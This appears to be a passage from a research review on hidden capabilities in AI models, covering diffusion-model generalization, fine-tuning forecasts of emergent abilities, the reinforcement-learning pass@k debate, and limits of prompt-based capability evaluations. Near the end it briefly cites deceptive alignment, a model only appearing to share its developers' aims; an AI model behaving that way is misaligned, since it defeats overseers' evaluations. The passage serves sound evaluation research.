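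## Hidden capabilities in large models

With an intervention, Park and colleagues' image network could draw small blue circles about 2,000 training steps before it drew them in response to ordinary prompts. If large models behave in the same way, a finished model may have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and it may have acquired them well before they showed in its behaviour. Researchers can look for hidden abilities in a single finished model, but to find out when the model acquired them, they have to apply the same intervention to checkpoints from throughout training. Most studies of larger models address only whether the abilities exist.

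### Image generators with more properties and values

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models from scratch on simple shapes, as Okawa and colleagues had done, but with six properties and more values for each. Their results support the finding that networks can draw unseen combinations of familiar values. With four shapes and eight colours, models trained on 24 of the 32 combinations scored perfectly on the other eight. Models trained on only eight combinations averaged 38% on the rest, with large differences between seeds. Adding combinations while keeping the total number of pictures fixed helped, but adding pictures of the same combinations did not.

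They also asked for values outside the training range. This is relevant to overprompting, in which Park and colleagues asked for a stronger blue than the training average. Networks trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels could draw a radius of 24 but failed at 27 and above. Accuracy outside the range was 51.5% when a simple linear layer encoded the radius, and 7.1% with the wave-like encoding that transformers often use for positions. Overprompting can therefore fail on a network that has the ability, because the exaggerated prompt is unfamiliar. Stronger classifier-free guidance extended the upper limit only from 22 to 24 pixels in a separate run, and very strong guidance made the results worse.

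The form of the prompt affected accuracy even inside the training range. When Sethi and colleagues replaced the numbers with sentences passed through CLIP, a separately trained text-processing network, the model still drew every size it had trained on, but its accuracy on sizes in between fell from 97% to 13%. This drop fits Park and colleagues' evidence that prompt processing can be the bottleneck. It isn't evidence of a hidden capability, because the whole image network had trained with the sentences and may never have learned the sizes in between.

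Sethi and colleagues also prompted eight existing text-to-image models for red circles or arrows. The best, FLUX.2 klein, put the circle in the correct cell of a nine-cell grid 89% of the time, drew the right number of circles 58% of the time and pointed the arrow correctly 74% of the time. None of the eight followed the requested size better than chance. For each one-unit increase in the requested size, the circle's measured diameter grew by between 0.01 and 0.08 units, compared with one unit if a model followed the request exactly.

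Models trained on large collections of pictures can probably draw circles of many sizes, so the prompt may fail to control the size. But this experiment used only prompts, which can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. Adding a direction for "large" to the models' internal representations, as Park and colleagues did, would be a better test.

### The training objective and incomplete labels

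*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three binary properties and several kinds of image model. Diffusion models learned the unseen combinations, including those that differed in two properties from the nearest training examples. MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing from a fixed list of visual tokens, did much worse on these.

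The two designs differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Most of the improvement came from having the model predict continuous values instead of choosing tokens from a list. Then switching to a diffusion objective added less. The toy results on unseen combinations therefore may not apply to every kind of image generator.

They also found that a diffusion model progressed gradually when its pictures were compressed into continuous values, but more abruptly when they were compressed into codes from a fixed list. The concepts were the same and both versions ended with similar abilities, so the abruptness depended partly on how the pictures were represented.

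Incomplete labels impaired learning, as they did for Park and colleagues. Leaving each property out of 10% of the training prompts typically stopped the model from learning some unseen combinations, even though the test prompts were complete. Farid and colleagues saw the same pattern with text prompts. Their main tests measured what the model produced when prompted, so they do not show whether overprompting could have recovered the missing combinations.

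### Using a picture as the prompt

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model can produce something that its prompts fail to elicit. They trained one diffusion model on coloured handwritten digits, using 120 of 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. They trained another on CelebA photographs of faces, using 51 of 74 combinations of attributes.

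The method starts from one picture of an unseen combination. It makes copies with different amounts of noise and uses the model's predictions to move each copy to a nearby peak, a picture more probable than its immediate neighbours. It then selects the peaks that best match different parts of the original picture, combines them and uses the result to steer generation. An optional step trains a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the model, on 256 of the generated pictures.

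Wang and colleagues compared the results with other real pictures of the same combination. The score below combines how realistic the generated pictures are with how much of the real pictures' variety they cover.

| Method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest combination from training | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Original picture alone, with fixed random variation | 0% | 20.2% |
| Combined peaks | 63.0% | 15.6% |
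| Combined peaks and adapter | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The digit results are good evidence that the model contained information that helped it produce new combinations, since the original picture alone was useless. The face results are weaker evidence, because the original picture alone beat the combined peaks. The combined peaks gave more realistic faces but less variety.

Even the digits differ from Park and colleagues' circles. Each training combination had its own label, so the unseen combinations had no label and there was no ordinary prompt to test them with. The method also received a picture in which the properties were already combined, which is much more help than a direction for "blue". Because the experiments used fully trained models, they do not show when the ability appeared.

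### Fine-tuning as an early sign

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) is the closest large-model counterpart to Park and colleagues' timing experiment. It examines whether fine-tuning a weak language model could show when stronger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

The experiments used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU exam questions, school maths problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). With a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored near chance, while the larger models rose above it by the end of training. After fine-tuning on a task, weaker checkpoints also scored above chance, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker ones did too.

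Snell and colleagues describe accuracy with a flat line that turns upwards:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

*L* is the model's loss on ordinary text and *E* is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. *B* is the score before the rise and *A* is the steepness after it. The onset moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

E = k(log D)^α + C

where *k*, α and *C* are fitted numbers. If α is 1, each doubling of the data moves the onset by the same amount of loss. To predict the onset without fine-tuning, the researchers reduce *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

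They fitted these equations to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and compared the predictions with the larger models' results. The errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.064 units of loss, and they counted any prediction within 0.1 as a success. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The table compares the training compute of the first model above chance with that of the strongest model they needed for a successful prediction.

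| Task | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

This is useful but fragile. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 with one random sample of the fine-tuning data at each size and 1.557 with another. The margin of 0.1 is also fairly generous, since in a later example with LLaMA 2 models, improving the loss by about 0.15 required more than four times as many parameters.

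In that example, the researchers made a forecast without knowing the answer. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They predicted that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Newer models with different training data can't be used to test this forecast, because the test requires a larger model trained on the same kind of data.

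### Why fine-tuning does not give a date

The fine-tuned checkpoints succeeded before the prompted ones, as one would expect if the ability had been hidden. But the fine-tuned checkpoints might instead have learned the ability during fine-tuning, a possibility Snell and colleagues leave open.

Two of their experiments on MMLU suggest different conclusions. Prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged, did not move the onset, although it improved models that were already above chance. The simplest kind of low-rank adapter, which makes a very restricted change to the parameters, moved the onset about as far as full fine-tuning did.

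The adapter result suggests that much of the needed machinery was already there. However, *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent only if prompting or steering can bring it out. Prefix tuning, which is close to prompting, failed. It may have been too weak, since the researchers found that giving it more capacity made training unstable.

The dependence on data is a bigger problem for working out when an ability appeared. In the circle experiment, two different interventions began to work at about step 6,000, but in the language models the onset moved to earlier checkpoints as the fine-tuning data grew. With all the data for the grammar task, even the earliest checkpoint Snell and colleagues used was past the onset. The method therefore gives a different date for each amount of fine-tuning data, and none of them is clearly the date when the hidden ability appeared.

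### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

There is a similar dispute about the training developers use to improve reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a maths or programming problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

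They compare models using pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving the question is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a 40% chance of answering correctly on each attempt for half of the questions, and a 2% chance for the other half. Reinforcement learning raises the 40% to 90% but lowers the 2% to 0.1%.

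| Attempts per question | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | over 99% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in real models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on maths, and related models on programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts.

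A model can guess the final answer to a maths problem, so the researchers checked the reasoning by hand for some of the hardest questions that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such questions and had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24. Lucky guesses are much less likely on programming problems, where an answer has to pass a series of tests, and the curves crossed there too.

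This is strong evidence that a single attempt can miss an ability. The researchers didn't fine-tune the base models for the comparison or give them worked examples, so the test could not have taught them anything. But the ability was rare rather than hidden in the way the small blue circles were, since an ordinary prompt brought it out when the model had enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues go further and say that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. As evidence, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. However, they used only two maths problems, and perplexity averages over every token. A long answer could have low perplexity even if the base model was very unlikely to produce the one step that solved the problem.

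### Replies from longer training and harder tasks

Training can add some abilities while removing others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual questions through training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. Restricting training updates to questions on which all eight attempts had failed raised the model's pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the base model's. Updates from questions with higher success rates could reduce it. A model may therefore have learned something new even if its overall score fell.

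Comparing whole benchmarks gives better evidence here than counting newly solved questions. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a question on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. It would then have a 40% chance of solving the question at least once in another 256 attempts, without any training.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives the strongest counterexample, using a model that navigates mazes shown as pictures. On mazes with at least five steps and two turns, the base model never succeeded in up to 512 attempts. Reinforcement learning extended the model's range from two steps to about six and raised its success rate to about 10% on two-turn mazes that the base model had consistently failed.

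This shows that training can do more than pick out answers the base model already gives occasionally. It may still work by making individual steps more reliable. If each step succeeded 20% of the time, independently, a six-step path would succeed about once in 16,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed more than half the time. Because the step probabilities multiply, it is hard to distinguish a new ability from a more reliable old one on tasks with many steps.

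Training time could also explain some of the disagreement. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early reinforcement learning concentrates on answers that already work, which can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, while longer training encourages exploration and can widen that range. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually let their models overtake the base models.

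A method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. It finds questions near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This is consistent with the work of Yue and colleagues, who found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. In both cases, the teacher could have supplied the missing ability.

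The crossing curves support Yue and colleagues' account of the models they tested, but the maze result and the restricted updates are evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond the base model. Neither side's main comparison shows when the base model acquired its abilities during pretraining (the initial training on text). Researchers could find out by measuring pass@256 at a series of pretraining checkpoints.

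### Teaching an ability or revealing it

Any of these interventions, if strong enough, can teach the model an ability instead of revealing one. Different controls deal with different parts of this problem.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts without further training | The test taught the ability | Lucky guesses |
| Very little fine-tuning data | The model learned the whole task from the new data | It learned quickly from a few examples |
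| The same intervention on an untrained network | The intervention works without earlier training | Earlier training only made the task easier to learn |
| The same intervention on earlier checkpoints | The intervention works equally well at any time | Later checkpoints are better learners |
| The supplied material without the model's contribution | The material does all the work | The model and the material each supply part of the ability |

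Limiting the data helps because a few hundred maths problems are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, English and how to plan a solution, though they could still teach it the missing part. Even trivial learning can raise a score. For example, always giving the most common answer from the GSM8K training set scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues allow for this with an extra term that raises the flat part of the curve after fine-tuning.

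An untrained network is a limited control for testing whether a pretrained model has a hidden capability. If fine-tuning on 300 problems works on the pretrained model but fails on a network with random parameters, pretraining must have contributed something. But that could be a general ability to read and follow examples, which makes almost any new task easier to learn.

Comparisons with earlier checkpoints have the same weakness when the intervention involves training. Snell and colleagues' weakest checkpoints stayed near chance on MMLU and GSM8K even after fine-tuning. The later checkpoints may have gained the ability itself, or only become able to learn it from the available data. The second explanation is less plausible for Park and colleagues' results on circles, because their interventions didn't update any parameters.

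Another control would be to fine-tune the same checkpoint on an invented task that it could not have encountered in training, with similar difficulty and the same amount of data. If the model learned the invented task just as quickly, quick success on the original task would be poor evidence of a hidden ability. If it learned the original task much faster, the better explanation would be that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability. Matching the difficulty of the two tasks would be hard, but the comparison would at least measure how much the model can learn from fine-tuning.

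### Evaluations that rely on prompts

Capability evaluations often test whether a model can do something dangerous. A failure on one prompt shows that the prompt did not bring out the ability on that attempt, but it is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

A model can solve many more problems when it is allowed more attempts. On a set of 821 maths problems, Yue and colleagues found that a base model with 256 attempts at each problem solved a share over 40 percentage points higher than versions of it trained with reinforcement learning solved with one attempt. Some of the base model's answers may have been lucky guesses, but the gap is large enough to matter. An evaluator should allow many attempts wherever a user could easily check the results, for example by running a program.

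Fine-tuning also belongs in an evaluation if users will be able to fine-tune the model. The risk is then about the same whether fine-tuning teaches the ability or reveals it, because a user with the same data could obtain the ability either way. The distinction matters more when an evaluator wants to know what the model can do without further training, or at what point the ability first appeared.

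Fine-tuning currently gives limited warning when used for forecasting. Snell and colleagues could forecast up to about four times the compute ahead. They contrast this with OpenAI, which predicted performance 1,000 times ahead, but on tasks where models had already begun to improve. Their method also relies on having suitable training examples, and they warn that it may work less well for AI agents that have to combine many skills.

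Measurements inside the model could reveal information that prompting does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But the review also urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information inside a network.

Internal changes sometimes come after changes in behaviour. In the artificial language, attention to the subject of descriptive sentences did not increase substantially until well after the descriptor score had begun to climb, so it would have been too late to serve as a warning. Before relying on an internal measurement, evaluators would need to check in several training runs that it changes before the behaviour does.
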